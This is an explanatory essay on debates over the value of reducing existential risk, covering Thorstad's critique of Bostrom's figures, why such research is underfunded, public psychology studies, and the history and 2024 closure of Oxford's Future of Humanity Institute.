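In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's moral premises for the sake of argument but disputes his numbers. The journal *Ethics* published a later version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

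Bostrom's 10^16 lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries, and each century brings new risks. At a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries if it survives this one. Preventing extinction now therefore gains about five centuries of human life, including the present one. With Bostrom's population of a billion, each century contains a billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 saves about 50 lives in expectation, compared with the 100 million Bostrom calculated.

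Bostrom's result also depends on lowering the risk in later centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Thorstad concludes that the reduction in risk that Bostrom calls tiny may be enormous, and that most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

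Pessimism about the future therefore weakens the case for acting, and Thorstad remarks that many people in this debate may have been making arguments that help the other side. If the risk were 1 per cent per century instead of 20, the same cut would be worth about 1,000 lives instead of 50, because humanity could expect to survive longer.

Thorstad applies the point to a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on a $250 billion investment in biosecurity. They assumed the investment would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20 per cent per century from all causes and assumes that the investment would help only in this century. The cost then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, it is $1,800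 to $5,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a donor would save many more years of life by giving to them. A health ministry in a rich country might still fund the biosecurity programme, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

The usual reply is that this century, or the next few centuries, will be unusually dangerous. Ord and others hope that once humanity has learned to control its most powerful technologies, the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Surviving this "time of perils" would then secure the long future, and Bostrom's calculation would be roughly right. Thorstad agrees that the argument would then hold, but he doubts this will happen, because the risk would have to fall by many orders of magnitude and remain low for the rest of human history.

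Defenders of the argument do not need to be confident that the risk will fall in this way. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected number of future lives is still 10^14, and Bostrom's cut in risk is worth a million of them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also rejects Thorstad's conclusion. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), he mentions the estimate of 10^52 future people. With a number that large, a far smaller chance of lasting safety would be enough.

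Thorstad also objects that Bostrom counts how many people the Earth could support instead of how many there are likely to be. Birth rates have fallen below the replacement level in most developed countries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. A 10^−8 share of that total is 200 to 300 lives.

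Some people expect birth rates to recover, either because groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population or because technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling fast even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and disposable nappies have not reversed the trend. He is right that nobody should assume the population will be near the planet's limit. But projections over centuries are very uncertain, and even a modest chance of recovery would raise the expected number of future people well above 30 billion.

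Even if humanity settles space, the value of preventing extinction depends on how fast humanity grows. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. A million dollars spent on survival then does more good than the same sum spent on global health, provided the yearly risk of extinction is below 0.0135 per cent. Thorstad changed one assumption, so that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving to the next. This lowered the threshold almost tenfold, to 0.00145 per cent.

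None of this affects the version that counts only living people, since it gives no credit for later centuries.

### Small probabilities, discounting and future people

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or buy a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing 10^16 future lives. The gamble has a hundred times the expected value, but most people would save the million. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles fanaticism. Some, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, argue that it can be rational to ignore very small probabilities.

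People do act on small probabilities. They wear seat belts, which have less than a one in a million chance of saving them on a typical journey. The comparison is imperfect, because people make billions of car journeys and seat belts reliably save many lives every year, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. A better reply is that the probabilities aren't always tiny. Shulman and Thornley assume their programme has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it consisted of ten thousand equally useful grants, each would contribute one in ten million. A funder who refused every grant because each contributed a negligible amount would be turning down the whole programme.

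Discounting is a more serious objection to Bostrom's sum. Governments give less weight to a benefit the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, an endless future with a constant population is worth only about 33 years of benefits today, so almost all of the value of the billion years disappears. Economists discount money partly because it can earn a return and because future people will probably be richer. Neither reason makes a death matter less because it happens later. Even at 1 per cent a year, one death today would outweigh about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend. Some philosophers do defend a discount, on the grounds that it is acceptable to care more about people who are close to us. Shulman and Thornley's case does not depend on who is right, since it already includes a 7 per cent discount.

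The deepest disagreement is about how much weight to give people who may never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality requires us to make people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. If he is right, the absence of future generations is not a loss to anyone, and the difference between killing 99 and 100 per cent of people in Parfit's comparison is mainly the additional deaths. Thorstad notes that on this view even an astronomical number of missing lives may not matter, since each has no weight.

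John Broome, another philosopher, has pointed out a difficulty for this view. If creating a person with a good life and creating a person with an excellent life were each exactly as good as creating nobody, the two lives would be equally good, which is false. A defender of the view can answer that creating a person is neither better nor worse than creating nobody, without being exactly equal to it. Philosophers have not settled the question. Ord argues that extinction would also matter because it would waste what earlier generations built and handed down. That reason doesn't depend on the number of future lives, though it provides no figure for a cost-benefit analysis.

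### How much risk research removes

A funder who counts only living people can avoid most of these disputes, but still needs to know how much the money will reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Bostrom chose 10^−8 to show that even a tiny reduction would matter, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would buy a 1 per cent reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025, and to judge whether their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but judging whether the programme meets it still relies on intuition.

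The evidence is best for asteroids. Astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth, and they can estimate how many they have yet to find. In 2022 an American spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses a 2010 estimate that it would cost $250 million a year to monitor 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across and to test a way of deflecting one. It then calculates a cost per unit of risk removed, using Matheny's assumption that such efforts would be 50 per cent effective. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* also builds on Matheny's work, and sorts asteroids by diameter as the best available guide to how much damage they would do. Researchers on advanced AI and engineered pathogens have no comparable record of past events and no list of dangers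 to work through.

Research also affects the outcome less directly than a vaccine or a telescope does. It has to produce a useful finding, somebody with power over the technology has to act on it, and the action has to work. Suppose a $100 million research programme has a 10 per cent chance of finding a new safeguard, governments have a 5 per cent chance of adopting it, and the safeguard would then lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The programme would cost about $2,400 per living person saved. If each of the three percentages is ten times too high, the cost is $2.4 million, and few people could say with confidence which estimate is closer.

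Some research may even increase the risk. The scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus were trying to control mice, and a method that makes AI systems easier to control may also lead companies to deploy them sooner. Large stakes don't help a funder who can't tell whether a project would raise or lower the risk, because multiplying the project's effect by 10^16 multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. Thorstad adds that if earlier models left out three important factors, they have probably left out others.

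## Why markets, states and academic disciplines are said to supply too little of this research

If research on extinction risks is worth far more than it costs, it is odd that governments, companies and universities haven't already paid for it, since none of them would survive human extinction. Authors in the field blame the shortfall on the incentives of states and companies, the way universities organise research, and the psychology of risk.

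### Public goods

A global public good benefits everyone in the world, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. A country that stops an engineered pandemic also protects people in countries that contributed nothing.

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A state that receives 4 per cent of the benefit would spend $10 billion to gain $4 billion, so it declines. A state that receives 25 per cent would gain $25 billion, so it pays, and the rest of the world gets $75 billion for free. Ten states with 4 per cent each could split the bill and each come out $3 billion ahead, but each would do better by letting the other nine pay. Even the state with 25 per cent will turn down a lot of worthwhile work, because it gains only if the total benefit is more than four times the cost. The Future of Humanity Institute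 (2017), which Oxford opened in 2005, concludes that individual nations will tend to underinvest in preventing such disasters.

Companies have a further reason to spend too little. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners can lose only the $10 billion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $100 million and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on safety. If the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, lists this "underdeterrence" among the reasons societies neglect rare catastrophes.

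Bostrom adds that even a world state would spend too little, because it would count only the benefit to people now alive. On his figure of 10^16 future lives, today's 8.2 billion people are less than one in a million of those who would benefit. He says future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more effort, but they cannot make the offer. This part of the argument assumes that future lives count.

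The rest of the model explains why small countries do little, but is less convincing for large ones. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output, so it could be either state in the example, depending on how one measures the benefit. Shulman and Thornley calculated that their programme would be worth more to Americans alone than it would cost. If they are right, the American government can't be holding back merely because foreigners would benefit too.

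The free-riding explanation is also in some tension with the claim that the stakes are enormous. If the $10 billion measure were worth $1 trillion to people now alive instead of $100 billion, any state that received more than 1 per cent of the benefit would gain by paying for it alone. So the more the measure would benefit living people, the harder it is to explain by free-riding why no large country has paid for it.

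Being a public good cannot by itself explain why research on human extinction would be underfunded. Basic science is also a public good, and governments fund it. They pay astronomers to study black holes, for example, even though anyone can read the resulting papers.

### Barriers inside universities

Bostrom argues that academics have written few papers on human extinction risks because the subject suits neither universities' departments nor their methods. Estimating the danger from an engineered virus takes a virologist and an epidemiologist, and deciding how much to spend on reducing it takes an economist and probably a philosopher. None of them can run an experiment on human extinction or compare past cases.

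He also warns that more money may not solve this. He expects a disproportionate share of new funds to go to minor risks that an established discipline can already study with familiar methods. Studying the areas he considers far more important, including machine superintelligence, nanotechnology, totalitarianism and advances in synthetic biology, would require researchers to make a less convenient change of direction.

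The best test of whether grant panels disadvantage interdisciplinary work is *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), which covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme funds basic research in every academic field. Most earlier studies had looked only at funded proposals or at a sample of proposals.

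Applicants to the programme had to choose their project's research fields from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues turned these choices into a score from 0 to 1, using a formula that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species in a nature reserve. A project in a single field scores 0. The score rises when the work is split more evenly between fields, and when the fields are less closely related, so a project by a biologist and an artist scores higher than one by a biochemist and a geneticist.

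The higher the score, the less likely the proposal was to win money. Their fitted curve is

log-odds of success = −1.355 − 0.403 × score,

which gives a 20.5 per cent chance of success at a score of 0 and 14.7 per cent at a score of 1. The pattern held in nearly all fields, and it remained when they allowed for the year, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. Large teams were not the problem, since proposals with more investigators did slightly better.

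The study can't show why interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Gabriele Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, suspects that single-discipline reviewers are the cause, and suggests that different kinds of interdisciplinary work may need different kinds of review. But Bromham and colleagues point out that the proposals may be less focused, or weaker on average.

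Either way, the disadvantage is too small to explain much on its own. If every proposal on extinction risk scored 1, applicants would win about 28 per cent fewer grants than those who stayed within one field. That would slow the subject's growth, but it wouldn't hold the literature to 150 documents a year. The figures may understate the barrier, because they exclude researchers who expected to fail and didn't apply. They also don't separate extinction research from other work, and single cases, such as the application that Cambridge and Oxford made for a European grant, can't show how proposals on extinction risk usually fare.

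The evidence for Bostrom's warning about easier topics is mixed. Jehn and colleagues found that a large share of the work is on AI, which Bostrom expected to lose out, but almost as much is on climate change, which was not among his priorities. The share on governance has fallen, while the share on newer and more specific topics, such as emergency food, has grown. They also found that researchers in many other disciplines mention catastrophic risk as a point for discussion, which they can do without leaving their field or persuading a grant panel, but rarely make it the main subject of their work.

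### The psychology of extinction

People's concern rises much more slowly than the number of victims, a tendency known as scope insensitivity. In an experiment from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked groups of Americans what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to human deaths the same way, a risk to eight billion lives will not seem much worse than a risk to eight million.

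Wiener combines this with a problem of memory. In the "tragedy of the commons", everyone has a reason to overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but communities can learn from watching their catch shrink and agree on limits. His "tragedy of the uncommons" concerns disasters so rare that nobody has learned from one. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and here they have none to recall. Wiener thinks experts worry more than the public about rare global catastrophes, although they often complain that the public worries too much about risks such as plane crashes. He doesn't conclude that every such catastrophe deserves a large budget, because a precaution against one may make another more likely.

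Rees had made a similar complaint in an editorial for *Science*, *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013). He wrote that people in rich countries worry too much about improbable air crashes and possible carcinogens in food, while technologies that already exist or may soon arrive could deal society "shattering blows". He thought it might be hard to convince the public, after so many disaster films and sensational news stories, that a real catastrophe could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis and do far more damage. He conceded that some of the scenarios may be science fiction, but he wanted more serious study of the rest. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2014), he said that governments and corporations were "in denial" about unlikely but catastrophic new risks. By then he had co-founded a Cambridge centre that hoped to do the research he was asking for. His being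 a former president of the Royal Society helped the subject get attention, but the editorial is one scientist's opinion of how people think.

Cass Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that memory can lead people to overreact or underreact to unlikely disasters. People who can easily recall an attack or accident may take excessive precautions against another, while those who can recall nothing similar will do too little. This fits Wiener's account, but it also means that psychology alone would not keep a subject underfunded forever, since one frightening event could bring in more money than researchers could use well.

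#### How people compare extinction with lesser disasters

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see little difference between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. They presented three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make humanity's recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Those who chose the latter considered extinction "uniquely bad".

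They put the question to 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Each participant saw one version. In one version, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. In another, participants were reminded to consider long-term consequences. The last described a future without war, crime or depression for any humanity that survived.

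| Version | British adults | Americans | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.*

Parfit's guess about most people was right. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who see the standard version think about the victims and forget the future. More of them judge extinction uniquely bad when the victims are easier to ignore, or when the question mentions the future. Every change had a clear effect, except that the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder that extinction would leave "no future for humanity" is the least convincing test, because participants saw it just before they answered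 and some may have taken it as a hint.

The team also asked 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the standard version and gave the expected ranking, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad. This view may be what motivates them, or they may have picked it up from reading Parfit and Bostrom.

The majority's answer is not necessarily a bias, because someone who shares Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people should give the same answer after any amount of reflection. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, participants were close to neutral on whether a new happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many of them may disagree with Parfit.

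A society does not have to find extinction uniquely bad to fund research on it, because the risk of a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity would be reason enough. In the same survey, 78 per cent of participants said extinction would be bad, and on average they considered work to prevent it somewhat more deserving of money than areas such as education and health care.

#### What people would spend

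That last answer depends heavily on how people are asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, and 63 per cent agreed. But when another 251 Americans had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

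Respondents gave prevention a low ranking even though they generally thought extinction was possible. The median American put the chance this century at 5 per cent, but said it would have to reach 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority. In a Chinese sample of 143, the median figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for extinction than the other half did, with a median of 9.5 per cent compared with 20 per cent, as one would expect if scope insensitivity had been at work. But when they had to divide limited resources between extinction and problems such as health care, they gave extinction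 no more weight than the other half did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value also left priorities unchanged, though it lowered participants' median estimate of the danger from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

The usual psychological explanation, that people would care more if they understood the numbers, is poorly supported here. But a short lesson may not be enough to change a lifelong view, and Coleman's team did not examine in detail how much more people care about those already suffering.

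One of their results suggests a simpler explanation, which is that voters have little reason to demand a few hundred million dollars more if they believe that trillions are already being spent. The median American thought that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk and that it should spend 11 per cent. Two per cent would be about $2 trillion a year, some 20,000 times Ord's estimate of $100 million, though participants may have counted armies, hospitals and wind farms, which Ord left out.

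### Climate science and pandemic research

Climate science and infectious disease research also produce global public goods, but they are much better funded. During the 2010s, the US government alone spent more than $2 billion a year on research into global environmental change, and more than $4 billion a year through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Both fields cross disciplines, and climate scientists ask people to act to benefit later generations.

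One difference is that research on climate change and pandemics produces something useful along the way, whereas a study of whether humanity could recover from a nuclear winter does not. Climate scientists' satellites and computer models also improve weather forecasts, which farmers, airlines and armies are willing to pay for. A laboratory that prepares for the next pandemic can also develop a seasonal flu vaccine for a company to sell. A state that funds such work keeps a good part of the benefit at home, so it has less reason to wait for other states to fund it.

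Universities had departments of meteorology and medicine long before anyone worried about global warming or engineered viruses, so specialists already in post could take up the new problems without changing careers. Climate scientists also had a measurement that anyone could check. Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii in 1958, and the level has risen ever since.

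Experience also matters. COVID-19 showed how fast researchers can change direction after a disaster. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the life sciences which found that papers on the new disease multiplied in 2020 while papers on every other topic declined. The shift took less than a year, so disciplines are less rigid than some of their critics suggest. Researchers had a virus to sequence and patients to treat, and governments urgently wanted results.

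Generous research budgets do not prove that the worst threats get enough attention, because ordinary threats attract money more easily. Companies can sell a flu vaccine every winter, but they may never find a customer for a defence against a virus designed to kill everyone.

Asteroids make a better comparison, since a large one could cause extinction and nobody alive has experienced such an impact. In 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. Four years later NASA set a goal of finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within a decade. By the early 2020s it was spending over $100 million a year on planetary defence. The United States therefore paid for a global public good without waiting for other countries. The comet had shown the danger, astronomers already had telescopes, and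 NASA could set a target and check whether it had met it. The programme also supports Bostrom's warning about where money goes, since he ranked asteroids near the bottom of his list of dangers.

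## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

In 2005 James Martin, a British computing entrepreneur who wrote books about the future, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, to found an interdisciplinary school now called the Oxford Martin School. Bostrom, by then a philosopher at Oxford, used a small part of the money to open the Future of Humanity Institute, the first university institute to study the risk of human extinction, and to employ a few people for three years. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, whose members helped choose its staff.

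The fullest record of what followed is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who worked there from 2006 until it closed, warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

### Money and growth

At first Bostrom had three salaried researchers. The European Union paid for their first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human mental abilities. A member of the institute, quoted by Sandberg, said they had too little unrestricted money, so they had to "chase academic funding pots" and do some work that mattered less to them. They kept part of their time for the questions they cared about, and in 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks and published the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

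Around 2010 the institute wound down most of its work on human enhancement. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). It was a bestseller, and the institute's income rose steeply afterwards.

| Years | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Martin's school, with a private donor | £1.4 million |
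| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Other private donors | £0.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

*Main sources of income in Sandberg's report, rounded. The European Research Council also awarded €2 million, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, $1.8 million.*

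Open Philanthropy's second grant was three times as large as everything the school, Amlin and private donors had given in the first decade. Sandberg says the donation behind it was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. The grant came with few conditions, so the institute could choose its own subjects. The institute built up teams on biological risk and AI governance (the rules and institutions that guide how people develop and use AI), paid for doctoral students, and hired young researchers for two years each to find their own questions. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic it had about 40 staff, none of whom had to teach.

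### Mistakes in safety reports

One of the institute's best-known papers came from its early, poorer years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after a scientific report has put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of the catastrophe is

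P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only the first factor, P(X | A). Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term of the sum is then one in a million, and the total is a thousand times the report's figure. This correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, such as one of 10 per cent, but it dominates when the reported probability is very small, as it often is in reports on human extinction.

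One in a thousand is a fairly low estimate of how often scientists get things wrong. Ord and his co-authors cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish between errors in theories, models and calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which was then undiscovered. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb had an adequate theory in 1954, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium, so the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

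They then applied this to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis had put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the risk.

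Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still there. In 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a flaw in this argument. Physicists had overlooked Bostrom's point from 2002 that any observer will find a history of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead at when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before a disaster had struck, but the Earth formed comparatively late. From this they calculated that the yearly risk from colliders was below one in a trillion.

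When the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start, Ord and colleagues calculated the highest acceptable probability that it would destroy the Earth. This would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had justified such a low number. They wanted people from outside physics to examine the question before the collider started.

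The weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and his co-authors admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use. Someone who chose one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would have no reason to revise the original report. A flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. In the Brookhaven case, for example, correcting the mistake lowered the ceiling on the risk. Still, Ord and his co-authors make a good case against taking tiny probabilities at face value. One of the physicists who assessed the Geneva collider spoke at an institute event of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

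The paper also proposes adding independent arguments as a practical remedy. If three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The physicists in Geneva had already done something like this for black holes. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would keep an electric charge, and that even stable, uncharged ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

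A later paper by Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), is about why nobody has found signs of life elsewhere, although the galaxy has about 100 billion stars. One explanation is that technological civilisations usually destroy themselves, which would be bad news for ours. If a civilisation arises around a star only when nine conditions are met, each with a one in ten chance, the galaxy should hold about 100 civilisations, and the lack of any sign of them needs explaining. But nobody knows these chances. If each could be anything between zero and one in five, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but in about one case in five there are none at all. The lack of signs is then no great surprise, and it is much weaker evidence about humanity's prospects.

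None of this needed a laboratory or a large staff, and Tegmark worked in an ordinary physics department. But academics in ordinary departments rarely have a reason to write such papers. *Probing the Improbable* draws on particle physics, hospital dosing errors and probability theory, and it would have done little to help a young philosopher get a post in ancient philosophy or logic. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told the journalist Tom Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

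People who know the institute's work disagree about its quality. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, quotes Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, who thinks a good part of it was poor and perhaps even harmed the understanding of global risk. Baum, who ran a rival institute, told Ough that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their fame with substantial research.

### From the hiring freeze to the closure

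The institute's relations with the faculty were already strained when its income peaked. Staff told Ough that relations got worse after the faculty got a new chair in 2018. Sandberg reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money and hiring, though it allowed occasional exceptions after negotiation. One researcher, Jan Kulveit, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered him money to extend it to the whole world. He wanted to use some of the money to hire outside software engineers, which made the grant too difficult for the university to accept, so he had to drop the plan.

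In 2021 the largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university and became an independent organisation. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, which Ough has read, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom believes it set back the institute's dealings with the administration by about a year. At some point the institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff say Oxford did not take this well. By June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size.

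In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to do so. In the email he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racist slur to describe how others would hear the claim. In an accompanying apology he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also wrote in the apology that unequal access to education and health care can lead to differences in cognitive ability, and that he was not an expert on whether genes also contribute. Many readers, including some of his own staff, thought the apology made matters worse. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

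During these years, senior staff considered handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department or leaving the university. None of these plans was carried out. Many of the senior staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the decision the following March from a university technician who needed his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

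### Why it closed

The closing statement attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* prints Oxford's statement in full. In it, the university says that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it decided on closure after doing so. It praises the institute's contribution but gives no reason for closing it. Bostrom says officials told him privately that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision. Oxford had not contradicted him when Ough wrote.

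The institute's closure and its date are undisputed. The freeze and the decision on contracts are on record from the institute's side, and Oxford did not deny them in its statement. The faculty's motives are much less certain. Ough sent the university detailed questions but received only its public statement, and the faculty's chair declined to comment. Ough therefore relies mostly on people who worked at the institute, and Bostrom hosts Ough's chapter on his own website.

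The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email, and by then the institute had already lost many of its staff, so the email cannot have started its decline. The scandal and the collapse of FTX in late 2022 may each have made the faculty less willing to renew the contracts. FTX was the cryptocurrency company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruism. Some of the institute's staff had spent the summer of 2022 travelling to the Bahamas, where he was planning to give large sums to causes like theirs.

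Several former members think the institute brought some of the trouble on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed it for some years before he helped found the centre at Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university reprimanded staff for travelling without risk assessments and for using their own email accounts. Once the faculty had to pay the monthly charges for a SIM card the institute had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how others at Oxford would take what they said. These were small offences, and it is hard to believe that a faculty would give up its largest donation over them. They seem more like signs that neither side saw much reason to put up with the other.

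The faculty expected to hire philosophers who could teach its students for decades. The institute wanted to quickly hire biologists, computer scientists and people without academic careers, and didn't know which subjects it would need next. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The faculty felt it had to handle contracts and paperwork for dozens of people who taught none of its students and mostly worked outside its subject. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* calls the institute a "world-renowned interdisciplinary centre", but the school did not control the institute's appointments.

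More money did not solve this problem and may have made it worse. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant would have employed 40 people for more than three years at £100,000 a year each, but Sandberg reports that much of it went unspent because the faculty had too little capacity to hire and then stopped hiring. When the institute had little money, it had to publish work that academic funders would recognise, which the faculty also valued. Open Philanthropy's funding let the institute ignore grant panels, so it had less reason to produce such work, but it still needed the faculty's consent for every appointment.

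Its short contracts had a similar drawback. Bostrom hired people for two or three years so that he could take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 per cent received an extension. Because the contracts were short, the faculty could close the institute by letting them run out, without dismissing anybody.

### What became of the people, and of a second institute

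The AI governance team, which Allan Dafoe started in 2017, avoided this by leaving early. It has continued as an independent research organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has done well since leaving, which suggests that Oxford, rather than the subject or a lack of donors, was holding it back. But this is only one case, and AI governance attracted more interest from governments and companies in those years than most of what the institute studied.

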